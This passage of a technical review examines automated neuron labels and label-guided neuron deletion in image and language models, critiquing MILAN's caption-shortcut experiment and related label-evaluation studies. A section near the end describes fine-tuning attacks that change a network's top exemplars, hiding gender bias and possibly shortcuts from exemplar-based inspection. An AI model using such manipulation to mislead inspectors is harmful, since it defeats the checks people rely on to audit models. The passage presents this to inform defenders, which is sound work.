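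The recovered fraction accounts for how much accuracy there was to recover, but it has two weaknesses. When captions do little harm to begin with, a tiny gain produces a large fraction. The numerator also includes any improvement that has nothing to do with captions. If the 13 deletions had also raised accuracy on uncaptioned photographs by one point, for example, about one of the 4.9 points would come from a generally better network and only the rest from weaker caption reading. The paper gives no score for the edited network on uncaptioned photographs, so readers cannot separate the two effects or tell whether the edit damaged ordinary use.

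### When to stop deleting

Adversarial accuracy rose as the researchers deleted text neurons, peaked, and then began to fall. Choosing the best number of deletions from that curve means tuning the edit on the test set. Because the peak is the highest of about 25 points, it is partly due to luck, and accuracy with the same number of deletions would likely be a little lower on new photographs.

The researchers acknowledge that in practice nobody can keep testing a model on an adversarial set while editing it, and they propose using the validation set instead. Their rule is to choose the largest number of deletions before validation accuracy falls permanently. That gives 8 neurons and a gain of 3.1 points. Because the rule doesn't require misleading photographs, 28% is the better estimate of what an editor could have achieved without knowing the answers in advance. Several other rules would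 also be sensible, but the paper doesn't try them.

Between 8 and 13 deletions, adversarial accuracy rose by another 1.8 points even though validation accuracy had begun its lasting decline. This is roughly what one would expect if those five neurons helped the network read captions. Removing them would then lower accuracy on the validation photographs, where the captions are right, and raise it on the test photographs, where they are mostly wrong.

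If that reading is correct, the stopping rule may end the edit just as it starts to work. The rule treats a fall in validation accuracy as a sign of damage, but a network that relies on captions should lose accuracy on correctly captioned photographs when it stops using them. An editor could avoid this problem by measuring accuracy only on the uncaptioned half of the validation set, where it would fall if the deletions harmed object recognition but not if they only stopped the network from using captions.

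### The ranking may spare the neurons that matter most

The order of deletion has a similar problem. The captions in the validation set are always right, so a neuron that passes caption information to the output helps the network on about half of the photographs in that set. This raises the neuron's importance score, which puts it near the end of the deletion list.

In an invented example, neurons A and B both respond to lettering. Removing A lowers the network's accuracy by 4 points on captioned validation photographs and doesn't change it on uncaptioned ones, so A's score is about 2 points. The later layers don't use B, so its score is zero. The procedure deletes B first, which changes nothing, and might never reach A, the neuron the editor wants to remove.

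Deleting 13 of the least important text neurons still changed the result by 49 photographs. One plausible explanation is that captions and objects agree in the validation set and conflict in the test set. When a photograph of a truck has "truck" in the corner, the object and the caption both support the same answer, so the network can lose a little evidence from either and still answer "truck". If the caption is "airline" instead, the evidence for the two answers may be close to balanced, and slightly weakening the caption's effect can change the answer back to "truck". A neuron can therefore seem unimportant on validation photographs and still matter on misleading ones. The paper does not test this explanation.

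The researchers could have got a more suitable ranking from the data they already had. They knew which validation photographs had captions, so they could have scored each neuron separately on the two halves and subtracted:

$$D_i = I_i^{captioned} - I_i^{plain}$$

A neuron with a high $D_i$ would help mainly when a caption is present, so deleting the text neurons with the highest $D_i$ first would target caption reading directly. In the example above, A would score 4 and B would score 0, which reverses their order. It is unclear whether this would have recovered more than 44%, since removing the most influential neurons may also do more unintended damage.

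The scores are also coarse. With 1,000 validation photographs, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and removing one of 1,024 channels will often change the answer on only a few photographs. Many of the 300 neurons probably had equal or nearly equal scores. If so, their order was partly arbitrary, and so was which 13 came first.

### One network and 49 photographs

A net gain of 49 photographs means that the edit corrected 49 more answers than it spoiled. The paper does not report either count, and the strength of the evidence depends on both. If $b$ photographs go from wrong to right and $c$ go from right to wrong, the net gain is $b - c$. If the edit were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, chance would give this difference a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b + c}$.

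If the edit corrected 124 answers and spoiled 75, the standard deviation of the net gain would be about $\sqrt{199} \approx 14$, so the gain of 49 would be roughly 3.5 standard deviations from zero. With the same amount of turnover, the gain of 31 photographs from 8 deletions would be about 2.2 standard deviations from zero. These invented counts suggest that the choice of test photographs is a poor explanation for the larger gain, even allowing for the researchers having picked the best point on the curve. That choice could more easily explain the smaller gain.

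This calculation covers only the chance variation from the choice of photographs, not the variation from training the network. The results come from a single ResNet18, trained once. A second network with different random starting weights would arrange its features differently, so MILAN would flag a different set of neurons, the ranking would change, and the gain might be 2 points or 8. Training ten networks with different starting weights would have shown how much the recovered fraction varies, and would not have taken much computing on a dataset of 10,000 images.

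The choice of classes and captions adds further uncertainty, because every caption appears in the same corner and is one of ten known names. A network can learn to detect ten particular strings in one place without learning much about lettering in general. Shortcuts in real photographs are less uniform, so this experiment gives little idea of how well the procedure would work on them.

### Were the labels responsible?

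To test whether their sorting procedure alone could explain the gain, the researchers dropped the label filter, ranked all 1,024 neurons by importance and deleted the least important first. Accuracy on the adversarial set improved by less than one point, or fewer than ten photographs. So removing unimportant neurons helps slightly whatever their labels, and restricting the deletions to text-labelled neurons adds about 4 more points. This is the experiment's best evidence that the labels carried useful information.

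The control is not quite a fair match, though. Its 13 neurons are the lowest-ranked 1.3% of all 1,024, whereas the 13 text neurons are the lowest-ranked 4.3% of 300. The control may therefore include more neurons that the network hardly uses, and deleting those would barely affect any test result. Its deletions may have disturbed the network less, as well as being less well targeted. But the unfiltered list also contains the text neurons. If they were spread evenly through it, about four of the first 13 deletions would have hit one, making the control look better than a list without text neurons. A comparison with equally important neurons without text labels would remove both problems.

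Three other controls are missing. The simplest would be to delete 13 of the 300 text-labelled neurons at random, many times. If random picks did as well as the ranked ones, the importance scores would be adding nothing and the labels would explain the whole recovery. If random picks did much worse, perhaps because they destroyed useful features, the result would depend on both the labels and the ranking. If they did better, that would support the suspicion that the ranking spares the wrong neurons.

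The paper does not list the layers that the 13 deleted neurons came from. If many of them came from one group of layers, some of the gain might come from removing neurons from that group, regardless of what those neurons respond to. Deleting random neurons, with the same number from each layer as in the original 13, would test this.

The hardest competitor for the labels would be a method that finds caption neurons without describing them. An editor who already suspects printed names can take a photograph $x$, print a name on it to get $x_{text}$, and measure how much each neuron's activation changes on average:

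$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x_{text}) - f_i(x)\big]$$

A large $s_i$ shows directly that a neuron responds to printed names. Choosing neurons by $s_i$, like searching the labels for keywords, requires the editor to know that text is the problem. It also avoids a weakness of the search, which treats a neuron for road signs and a neuron for corner captions alike if both descriptions contain the word "text". If deleting the neurons with the highest $s_i$ recovered as much accuracy as deleting the labelled ones, the labels would be convenient but not necessary for an editor who knows about the shortcut. They would still be valuable to an editor who doesn't know about it and reads the descriptions looking for anything odd. The MILAN experiment did not test this use, because the researchers planted the shortcut and knew which words to search for.

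### Deleting neurons by the wording of their labels

The paper reports another set of deletions that is relevant to whether labels predict what a neuron does for the network. The researchers took a ResNet18 already trained on all of ImageNet, with no printed captions, and used MILAN to describe its neurons. They scored each description in seven ways. Four scores counted its nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. The other three measured its length, the depth of its grammatical structure, and the greatest difference in meaning between any two of its words. They calculated that difference as the distance between word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together.

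For each score, they deleted the highest-scoring neurons first, 2% of the total at a time, and tracked accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs until about 16% were gone. They compared these accuracy curves with those from five runs in which they deleted neurons in random order.

Deleting neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions made accuracy drop faster than deleting random ones. The researchers interpret these neurons as detecting attributes, such as colour, and spatial relations, such as the space above an object. Deleting neurons whose descriptions combined very different words reduced accuracy substantially less than deleting random ones. So a label's wording contains some information about the effect of deleting the neuron, even though MILAN writes the label from exemplars alone.

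The neurons' layers could also explain the result, however. According to the paper, neurons with adjectives in their descriptions are most common in the early layers, those with prepositions in the middle layers, and those with very different words in the late layers. The early layers of a ResNet18 are narrow, and everything later depends on them. Each step of the experiment removes about 20 neurons. Taking all 20 from the first layer would remove almost a third of its 64 channels, while taking them from the last group would remove only 4% of 512. Random deletions take about half of their neurons from the last group. An ordering that favours early layers should therefore do more damage than the random runs even if the descriptions were meaningless, and an ordering that favours late layers should do less.

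Deleting random neurons, with the same number from each layer, would show how much of the effect remains after accounting for layer. Without this control, the experiment supports only the weaker claim that labels differ between layers and layers differ in importance. Either way, it measures ordinary accuracy, while the caption experiment depends on whether a label's content identifies a feature that misleads the network.

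### Pasting objects into photographs

If a neuron has dissimilar words in its label because it responds to both dogs and cupcakes, the presence of one might lead the network to detect the other. Mu and Andreas had already used their logical labels to design "copy-paste" adversarial examples, in which adding an object named in a neuron's label to a picture changes the network's answer in a predictable way. The MILAN researchers repeated the test with their own labels.

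The researchers chose neuron 427, in the last group of layers, which MILAN had labelled "animals, vehicles, and vases". Its output goes straight to the final layer, so its weights there show which classes it supports. It strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers cut the central objects out of photographs containing things the neuron detects and pasted them into three photographs that contained none of those things. According to the paper, the network classified the edited pictures as something unrelated to the pasted object. In the example the paper highlights, the researchers pasted in a military vehicle and the network classified the picture as "amphibian".

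This example is less striking than it sounds. The paper describes "amphibian" as an animal-related class, but ImageNet's class of that name consists of amphibious vehicles. Classifying a half-track as an amphibious vehicle confuses two kinds of military transport, which is an ordinary mistake and doesn't show that the network mixes up vehicles and animals. The pasted object did override the photograph's original subject, but a large object in the middle of a picture would often do that.

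The test also used only three pictures, and the researchers chose the neuron and the objects by hand. They report no success rate over more attempts and no comparison with pasted objects that the label does not mention. The paper claims only that the test provides some evidence that such neurons make the network less robust.

Still, the two results together suggest that neurons with mixed labels may contribute little to ordinary accuracy and make the network easier to fool. If so, deleting them would make the network more robust with little loss of accuracy. Testing this would have required zeroing neuron 427 and showing the network the same pasted pictures again. If the wrong answers disappeared, the neuron would have been responsible for them; otherwise, the pasted object must have reached the output through other neurons. The paper does not report this test, so the caption experiment is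 its only direct evidence that deleting neurons by their labels makes a network more robust.

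## How often are automated labels wrong, and what does an error cost?

The MILAN experiment relied on 300 labels, and the researchers did not report how many were correct. Tests of other labels suggest errors are common. In one language model, even the best-scoring labels described only half of the inputs that activated their neurons, and about a third of the inputs they described did not activate those neurons. For image classifiers, accuracy depends heavily on the labelling program, and MILAN did poorly in a benchmark against newer programs.

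An edit can still work when a label is wrong, because the editor only needs to know whether the neuron responds to the unwanted feature and can test the neuron before deleting it.

### Precision and recall

A label can cover inputs that don't activate the neuron, such as "text" for a neuron that responds to striped awnings. It can also omit inputs that do activate the neuron, and some labels have both errors. If a neuron responds to lettering wherever it appears, the label "truck" wrongly includes trucks with blank sides and omits shop signs.

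For an editor who selects neurons by keyword, these errors turn into two kinds of wrong choice. Let $S$ be the set of neurons whose labels contain the keyword and $T$ the set of neurons that really respond to the feature. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Precision is the share of selected neurons that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant neurons that the keyword search selected.

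Suppose that 210 of the 300 flagged neurons truly respond to text, and that the search missed another 140 that do. Precision is 210/300, or 70%. There are 350 text neurons in all, so recall is 210/350, or 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a fairly good filter. Picking 300 of the 1,024 neurons at random would give a precision of about 34% and a recall of about 29%.

Deleting all 300 neurons in this example would remove 90 that have nothing to do with text. Losing them could lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, by an amount that depends on how much the network uses them. The deletion would also leave 140 text neurons in place, which could still pass the caption to later layers.

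The MILAN procedure is better at avoiding wrong deletions than at catching every neuron that should be deleted. It deleted the least important neurons first, so a mislabelled neuron that the network needs for recognising trucks would probably be near the end of the list and be kept. A neuron that the labels miss never enters the list, so the procedure cannot delete it. Such neurons may account for some of the 56% of lost accuracy that the edit did not recover, although a poor ranking would have the same effect.

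### MILAN's agreement with people

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compares MILAN's labels with human descriptions using BERTScore. This measure matches each word in one description with the word closest in meaning in the other, so a higher score means closer agreement. The researchers trained MILAN on six of their seven annotated networks and tested it on the one they left out. On four image classifiers, MILAN scored between .31 and .38. Network Dissection scored between .21 and .25 on the same networks, and Compositional Explanations scored at most .03.

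The human annotators agreed with one another less than MILAN agreed with them, scoring between .17 and .27 depending on the network. MILAN can score higher without describing neurons better than people do. It learned to write what a typical annotator would write, and a typical answer is usually closer to each person's answer than those answers are to one another. If three people guess a temperature as 18, 20 and 22 degrees, their guesses differ from one another by 2.7 degrees on average, while a program that always answers 20 differs from their guesses by an average of only 1.3.

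Length may matter too, because MILAN's shorter labels contain fewer of the unusual details on which two people are likely to differ.

*CoSy* points out a deeper limitation of both scores, which is that the annotators and the program all describe the images that activate the neuron most. If those images misrepresent the neuron, everyone can agree on the same wrong description. The MILAN paper presents the comparison as a sanity check of its models, not as direct evidence that the labels are reliable.

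Agreement was sometimes lower on unfamiliar networks. MILAN scored .28 when it was trained only on neurons from AlexNet, an older image classifier, and then described neurons in the much deeper ResNet152. It scored .27 when it was trained on image generators and then described classifiers. The ResNet18 in the caption experiment was unfamiliar in another way, because its training photographs had class names printed on them. The paper gives no agreement score for that network.

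### What MILAN's three kinds of failure do to a keyword search

The paper sorts MILAN's mistakes into three kinds, and each would affect a search for text neurons differently.

When the label for something unfamiliar is wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments, a keyword search can wrongly select the neuron or miss it, depending on whether the label contains the keyword.

A vague label such as "similar color patterns" lowers recall, because the search would miss a lettering neuron with that label. It hardly affects precision.

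MILAN also sometimes describes the surroundings of the highlighted region, as when it labelled the crowd detector "athletes". In the caption experiment, it might label a neuron that responds to the word "truck" as "trucks", or give a truck detector a label about text if most of its exemplars have a printed name in the corner. The masks should prevent such errors, but did not for the crowd detector.

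### Why the strongest examples mislead

MILAN labels a neuron from only 15 images, all drawn from the top 1% of its activations. Zero ablation also removes the weaker activations that later layers receive. A label can therefore describe those images correctly but cover only a small part of what ablation removes.

The apparent pattern can also depend on which inputs the researcher collected. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

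For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of a briefcase or a pocket. Someone who had seen only one of these lists would have written a confident label, but the label would have been different for each list.

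The researchers repeated the exercise on 25 randomly chosen neurons, with two people reading each list. Both readers found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences, so the patterns were real. But they did not carry over from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, and both readers found a pattern for 82% of these. They suggest that this is because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection fills its own region of the space. The sentences farthest along almost any direction would then be similar to one another. If that is right, a coherent set of exemplars is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything.

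Image classifiers may be less prone to this, since the random rotation in the Network Dissection experiment destroyed most of the concept detectors. But that experiment used one merged dataset, so it does not show that the labels would stay the same on other photographs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Someone removing neurons could apply this by labelling every neuron twice, once with photographs like the training data and once with photographs like those the model will process in use. They could then treat any neuron with two conflicting labels as unlabelled.

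### Testing labels on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They chose the 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own assessment.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. For the second, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron did fire, and the language model judged whether the label covered them. The researchers also checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

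The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that their labels described, and the labels described 50% of the inputs that the neurons fired on. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

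An inaccurate label can get a high simulation score because the score uses only ten passages per neuron, five that activate it strongly and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal this error only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the simulation score had almost no correlation with accuracy on the new sentences (−0.1).

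The 64% precision and 50% recall are measured over inputs for a single label, whereas the editor's precision and recall are measured over neurons, so one pair cannot be converted into the other. The label "days of the week" poorly predicts when its neuron fires, but a search for neurons that respond to weekdays would still be right to return that neuron. A keyword search can therefore be more accurate than the labels it uses. Huang and colleagues did not evaluate such searches, so it is unknown how much more accurate they can be.

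#### Choosing neurons to change

Their second experiment is closer to editing a model, and the labels do worse in it. It tests whether the neurons with a given label carry the information the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers run this prompt but give the chosen neurons the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

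The researchers used tasks involving numbers, verbs, expressions of time, and places. They chose neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's score for the relevant label, by how closely the neuron's activations followed the relevant words, and at random. On most tasks, choosing by label worked about as well as choosing at random. For numbers, it worked better than random but still far worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

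Huang and colleagues conclude that using these labels to decide which weights to change would work about as well as picking neurons at random. This is a serious objection to editing by label, but they tested only one labelling program and one fairly old language model. They also replaced neurons' values instead of deleting the neurons, and none of their tasks involved a spurious feature. Still, the result strengthens the case for a control that the MILAN experiment left out, choosing neurons by how much their activations change when a name is printed on the photograph.

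The wording of labels also makes keyword searches harder. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta is included. Other labels name a general class and then narrow it, such as years, "mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". A search for "years" would return this neuron, but the label doesn't show whether deleting it would affect how the model handles 1995.

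### Drawing what the label names

*CoSy* applies a similar test to image classifiers. An image generator draws pictures of whatever the label names, and the program compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. If $A_1$ is the set of activations on the drawn pictures and $A_0$ the set on the photographs, the main score is

$$AUC = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } a < b}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}, \qquad a \in A_0,\ b \in A_1.$$

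A label's score is the probability that a drawn picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. A useless label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The researchers first tried the test on neurons in the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. The correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. So the test separates correct labels from random ones, at least for the kinds of object that ImageNet contains.

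They then scored labels for 50 neurons in a late layer of each of six networks. MILAN's averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 and CLIP-Dissect's from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which picks the concept whose photographs the neuron's activation best separates from the rest, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by the same kind of score, and three of the researchers behind the benchmark also worked on INVERT. Neither point applies to CLIP-Dissect, which scored almost as high.

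On a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the same design as the network in the caption experiment, MILAN averaged 0.61 and CLIP-Dissect 0.93. By this measure, MILAN's labels were only slightly better than random ones, though part of the gap between the two methods comes from MILAN labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". A keyword search for text wouldn't select neurons with those labels, so they could lower the search's recall but not its precision. MILAN's scores also varied a lot between neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the average doesn't show how well much more concrete labels like "words and letters" did.

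All the labelling programs tended to do worse on earlier layers of the ResNet18. This matters for the caption experiment because half the neurons MILAN described in it were located before the last group of layers.

### Each test misses some errors

A test may catch one kind of error well but miss another. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. They show it six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. For each possible label, they calculate recall (the share of activating pictures that the label covers), precision (the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron), and IoU (the overlap score that Network Dissection uses).

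| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of recall, precision and IoU, only IoU is highest for the correct label, "pet", alone. "Animal" is too broad but has the same perfect recall as "pet", while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision.

The researchers turned this into two checks for any method of scoring labels. The first randomly drops half of the inputs that a correct label covers, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both checks. The researchers tested 18 scores on neurons from vision and language models, and counted a score as passing if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the checks. Only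 five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (a measure designed for rare events).

Several common ways of checking labels failed to reliably detect labels that were too broad or too narrow. Asking people whether the strongest exemplars fit the label measures only recall, and this score never fell when the label became too broad. The simulation score for language models had a milder version of this weakness because so many of its test passages are strong exemplars. Both scores in *CoSy* had the opposite weakness, falling for only 53% and 60% of real neurons when the label became too narrow.

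The main cause is that most concepts are rare. If a neuron fires on one photograph in a thousand, doubling the number of photographs its label covers changes the right answer for only one more in a thousand, so a score that weights all photographs equally hardly changes.

An editor may still find a one-sided test useful. *CoSy* measures whether a neuron fires when shown drawn or printed text, which is enough to decide whether it responds to text at all. A neuron that responds to both text and dogs would rightly pass with the label "text". But the editor also needs to know what else the deletion will remove, and a test that starts from the label cannot reveal this. The editor has to look at everything that activates the neuron, even weakly, and see how much of it the label leaves out. Zaigrajew and colleagues scored LINE's labels with the same benchmark in 2026, so those results have the same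 limitation. The benchmark also suits LINE particularly well, since LINE chooses its labels by drawing pictures too.

### Sparse features that fail to fire

Sparse features often have cleaner exemplars than neurons, so the labels for features might be more reliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) checked whether a feature also fires on new text that resembles its exemplars. They define a feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts on which it fires.

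Their test used no labels. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the feature and had it write ten similar ones. If a feature fired on passages about watermelons, the new passages would mention watermelons in other settings. This method distinguishes a bad feature from a bad description, unlike Huang and colleagues' test.

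Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, all but 82 (about 6%) fired on more than half of the new texts, and only 23 (about 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the failures occurred because the new texts were poor examples, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real exemplars. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

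The figures probably make features look better than they are, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

If a feature has low sensitivity, deleting it will miss some of the inputs its label describes, because subtracting a feature changes nothing on inputs where it does not fire. One known cause is absorption, where a general feature does not fire because a more specific one fires instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that does not fire on algebra because algebra has its own feature. Deleting only the mathematics feature would leave the algebra feature in place, so a search for features to delete should include specific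 terms as well as the general one.

### Changing the exemplars on purpose

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the labeller. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) altered a trained AlexNet so that its neurons had different exemplars but its answers stayed almost the same.

They did this by training the network a little further on a loss with two parts:

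$$\alpha L_{attack} + (1 - \alpha) L_{maintain}$$

The second part penalises any change in the network's outputs. In one version of the attack, the first part penalises activation on the ten images that originally activated each channel most, which pushes those images down the ranking. In another, it rewards every channel in a layer for responding more to 100 chosen images than to anything else.

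The first version replaced the top images of the channels shown from the fifth convolutional layer and lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. The second version moved photographs of goldfish into the top ten images for many channels. A program that labels channels from those images would probably label all of these channels "goldfish", whatever else they respond to.

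The channels changed to some extent. The researchers ranked a large set of images by how strongly each activated a channel, before and after the attack, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.53 for the first version and 0.65 for the goldfish version. The channels therefore kept much of their ordinary behaviour, although their exemplars changed completely or in large part. Early layers were harder to manipulate.

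In one of the attacks, the researchers used MILAN's labels to pick 200 AlexNet neurons whose descriptions related to people, then trained the network so that pictures of men and women activated these neurons more equally. The exemplars became more balanced between the sexes, but the network's measured gender bias hardly changed, so an inspector who looked only at exemplars would have thought the network fairer than it was.

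The same method could presumably hide a shortcut. If a supplier pushed every photograph with lettering out of the top images for the neurons that respond to captions, a keyword search would miss those neurons, and the editor would conclude that there was nothing to delete. This is an inference, because Nanfack and colleagues did not relabel the altered neurons or try to delete them. Hiding a shortcut this way also requires a motive and access to the weights, so it is not a concern for an editor who trained the network.

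An editor who does not trust the supplier can use tests that don't depend on exemplars, such as printing words on photographs and recording how every neuron responds. The editor can also compute an artificial image that activates the neuron as much as possible and compare it with the exemplars. In the altered AlexNet, these artificial images barely differed from those of the original network, and one still suggested a cat detector even though most of the channel's top photographs were goldfish. But the researchers had not tried to disguise the artificial images, and an attacker who expected this check might be able to disguise them.

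### A noisy label as a first filter

The MILAN researchers describe their labels as "partial" and "potentially noisy", and use them only to narrow 1,024 neurons down to 300. They then test each of the 300 by removing it. At the hypothetical precision of 70%, this narrowing roughly doubles the share of neurons worth testing, from 34% to 70%.

This defence works only if the second test checks whether the label is correct. The importance score in the MILAN experiment did not check this, so a mislabelled neuron that the network hardly uses would pass as easily as one that responds to captions. The editor could catch the mistake by printing names on photographs and leaving in place any flagged neuron whose activation does not change.

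For a network as small as ResNet18, however, the filter saves very little work. Running a photograph through the network produces activations for all 1,024 neurons, so the editor could run the printed-name test on them all without any labels. The filter saves more when the second test requires deleting neurons one at a time in a large model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 labelled neurons, and deleting each in turn would mean running the whole test set that many times. A keyword that selected 1% of them would reduce this to about 3,000 runs. But Huang and colleagues' results suggest that those 3,000 neurons might include few of the ones that matter.

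Testing the flagged neurons also doesn't find the ones that the search missed. To estimate how many there are, the editor can apply the printed-name test to a random sample of unflagged neurons. In the invented example, 724 neurons are unflagged. If 19 of 100 sampled neurons respond to printed names, about 140 of the 724 probably do. The editor could then read the labels of those 19 and add words such as "sign" or "logo" to the search.

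## Why can removing a correctly labelled neuron fail?

A correct label describes which inputs activate a neuron, but the effect of removing the neuron depends on the later layers, which may ignore its activation, use it for several purposes, or get the same information from other neurons. MILAN's edit recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and this could have happened even if all 300 text labels had been correct.

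### Response and effect

Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing both what causes a component to activate and what effects its activation has. Labelling programs such as MILAN and CLIP-Dissect describe only what causes the activation.

Suppose two neurons are both correctly labelled "words and letters", both have an activation of 4 on a captioned photograph, and both feed directly into the score for "airline". The first has an outgoing weight of 0.5 and the second has a weight of zero. Deleting the first lowers the score by 2, while deleting the second doesn't change it.

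An early test of how well response predicts effect came from *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Its researchers measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its preferred class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time and checked whether deleting the selective ones did more damage.

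In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers.

The researchers tested preference for a class and note that they did not test preference for a feature such as lettering. They also measured damage over the whole test set. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with work by Zhou and others, who measured each class separately and found that a few neurons dominate the accuracy of particular classes. The two findings are compatible because, with 1,000 equally common classes,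 losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Neurons that respond to speckle

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tested whether the neurons that respond to a disturbance are the right ones to correct. The disturbance was speckle, a grainy noise in satellite radar images. Their main model, SARMAE, is a transformer that receives 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. They used synthetic scenes of edges, stripes and blocks, so they knew the true pixels and could score the model by how well its output correlated with them.

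They surveyed the responses of all 36,864 neurons in the model's 12 encoder layers, looked closely at some of the strongest responders, and identified 38 that respond selectively to speckle. When they rearranged speckle's pixel values, 37 of the 38 still responded more strongly to the result than to similar control textures. So the neurons mostly respond to the skewed brightness distribution that speckle produces. This test supports a description much more strongly than a set of exemplars does.

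With most of the image hidden, 36 of the neurons remained selective. The researchers ran the model on a scene with and without speckle, then copied these neurons' activations from the clean run into the noisy one. They computed the recovered fraction as in the caption experiment, but with correlation in place of accuracy. It was −2.5% (95% interval −4.9% to −0.1%), so correcting the neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse.

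Restoring 64 other neurons, about 2% of the first layer, recovered 44.1% on new scenes. The researchers chose these 64 by a score called attribution:

$$s_i = \sum_t \big(a^{C}_{it} - a^{S}_{it}\big)\,\frac{\partial r^{S}}{\partial a^{S}_{it}}$$

The first factor is the difference between neuron $i$'s clean and noisy activations at position $t$. The second is the gradient, which estimates how much the reconstruction score $r^S$ would change if that activation changed. A neuron scores highly only if speckle changes its activation and that change affects $r^S$.

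The control sets show that neither the number of neurons nor the size of the change explains the gain. Every row below except the first comes from a second set of new scenes.

| Neurons changed | New values | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 36 speckle-selective neurons | Clean, same scene | −2.5% |
| 64 chosen by attribution | Clean, same scene | 44.7% |
| 64 whose activations speckle changes most | Clean, same scene | 29.1% |
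| Three random sets of 64 | Clean, same scene | 0.2% to 5.1% |
| 64 chosen by attribution | Clean, different scene, size of change matched | −20.2% |
| 64 chosen by attribution | Their average over clean scenes | −34.4% |

The last row is a form of mean ablation. The 64 neurons carry information about the scene, so replacing their noisy values with a constant also removes the information that was still useful. Deleting a neuron can therefore do harm even when correcting its value would help. On clean images, setting the 64 neurons to their averages lowered the correlation by 0.042, compared with at most 0.0018 for six control sets.

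The selective neurons might still have helped indirectly by changing in response to the restored ones. To test this, Singh and Krishna restored the 64 while holding the 36 selective neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the gain remained.

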